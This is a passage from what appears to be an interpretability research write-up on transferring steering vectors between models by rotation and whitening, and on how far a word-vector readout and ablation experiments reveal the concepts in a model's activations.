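| Rotation after whitening each model's word vectors | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Murphy and Brostow say that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering. That figure is the ratio of these correlations (0.78/0.85 or 0.72/0.78), so it measures the pattern of side effects, not the strength of the steering. In late layers, both maps raised the chosen word's log-probability by 17.6, slightly more than the receiving model's own vector did.

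Rotated vectors also work between some models of different kinds. Qwen3-VL-2B misidentified a dog as an elephant after its image features were shifted by the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. In tests with two photographs side by side, adding such a difference to one half changed the reported object in that half alone 92% of the time.

### A natural inner product or similar training?

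Murphy and Brostow prove that a rotation, with an overall scale, fits two models' word vectors if and only if the inner products between the words are proportional. In that case, pushes of equal length have proportional first-order side effects in the two models. The rotation therefore restates the similarity without explaining it, and its success needn't mean that networks share a natural inner product.

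Normalisation doesn't explain it either, because it fixes the angles within each model without making two models agree. Murphy and Brostow trained image classifiers with a different operation in place of LayerNorm, and the rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map. They call this test inconclusive because the replacement, like LayerNorm, allows only changes of basis that preserve angles.

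A convolutional video classifier is a more informative case, because its ReLUs leave each channel's scale arbitrary and so don't fix the angles between its vectors. Yet when its vectors were rotated and used to steer five video transformers, the intended action became the top prediction on 57–98% of clips in four of them. Something in training, perhaps the initialisation or a penalty on large weights, must have kept the scales even enough for a rotation to work.

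Similar training data probably explain some of the agreement between language models. Word co-occurrence and GloVe, an older set of word vectors, could predict part of the cosines, but removing that part lowered the late-layer similarity only from 0.78 to 0.72. However, those statistics capture a small part of what text has in common. Image classifiers trained without text still showed some agreement with language models. A rotated vector from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and two-thirds of that effect was shared with related classes.

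For these classifiers, the rotation achieved 84–85% of the best linear map's effect. This is weaker evidence for a rotation than it looks, because the linear map was fitted with a penalty on large entries. Murphy and Brostow show that as this penalty grows, the linear map approaches the matrix from which they compute the rotation. There was little shared signal, so the penalty chosen by cross-validation was large in at least one direction of transfer, and the two maps were bound to be similar.

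The whitened rotation also counts against giving the Euclidean inner product special status. Whitening, which rescales each model's word vectors by their own covariance, closed most of the gap to the best linear map. Complete whitening would make the cosines independent of the basis, but by the earlier argument it would also remove everything an invertible J adds to the unembedding vectors. Weighting by the covariance of real activations avoids this, because the activations come from the layer itself. Murphy and Brostow obtained a similarity score of 0.91 with that weighting, and it fell to 0.58 when they replaced J with the identity matrix and kept the same activations.

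I think the results are consistent with normalisation making Euclidean angles meaningful within a transformer, and with similar tasks and data making those angles similar across models. They don't show that any one inner product is a property of the function itself.

### Where the kinds of evidence meet

The derivations, the rescaling check and the interventions all support using the lens to find candidate concepts. The ranking of words doesn't depend on the basis or on the scale of the stream, and changing the activation along a highly ranked word's vector can change the answer. Mazaheri independently found the same effect in the language task, where removing the donor language's word vector from the patched stream at layer 39 lowered the rate of the predicted wrong answer by 11 to 19 percentage points. Removing an equal length along a random direction had almost no effect, and on average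 neither did removing the vectors for other languages.

The interventions gave different results for how much of the model's reasoning depends on these vectors. At least half of Mazaheri's effect remained after he removed the word vector, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that little of theirs remained when they held many words' J-space coordinates fixed throughout the network. Mazaheri removed only one direction at one layer, so later layers could have restored the concept or used related words. The models and tasks also differed.

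The sparse decomposition has less support than the ranking. Its weights depend on the inner product and on how many words the fit may use. Mazaheri found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's weight and its percentile rank in the readout. A word ranked 13,332nd could receive a positive weight while one ranked third received none. Overlap between word vectors can produce such differences even with the right inner product, so they aren't evidence of a wrong basis. But they make a concept's absence from the decomposition poor evidence that it is absent from the activation.

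Independence from the basis also doesn't settle how to measure the ranking. Mazaheri compared prompts that required the model to identify the language with prompts that didn't. The language's visibility differed most between the two sets at layer 26 when he used percentile ranks, and at layer 41 when he used the logarithm of the rank. Percentiles hardly distinguish first place from twenty-fifth in a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, so they compress the differences near the top, where the effect was largest.

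The choice of inner product for steering could be tested more directly. If Σ is the covariance of the layer's activations, Σvₜ is a displacement that doesn't depend on the basis. One could steer along vₜ and along Σvₜ, adjust the strengths so that the chosen word's score rises by the same amount in both cases, and compare the effects on unrelated words.
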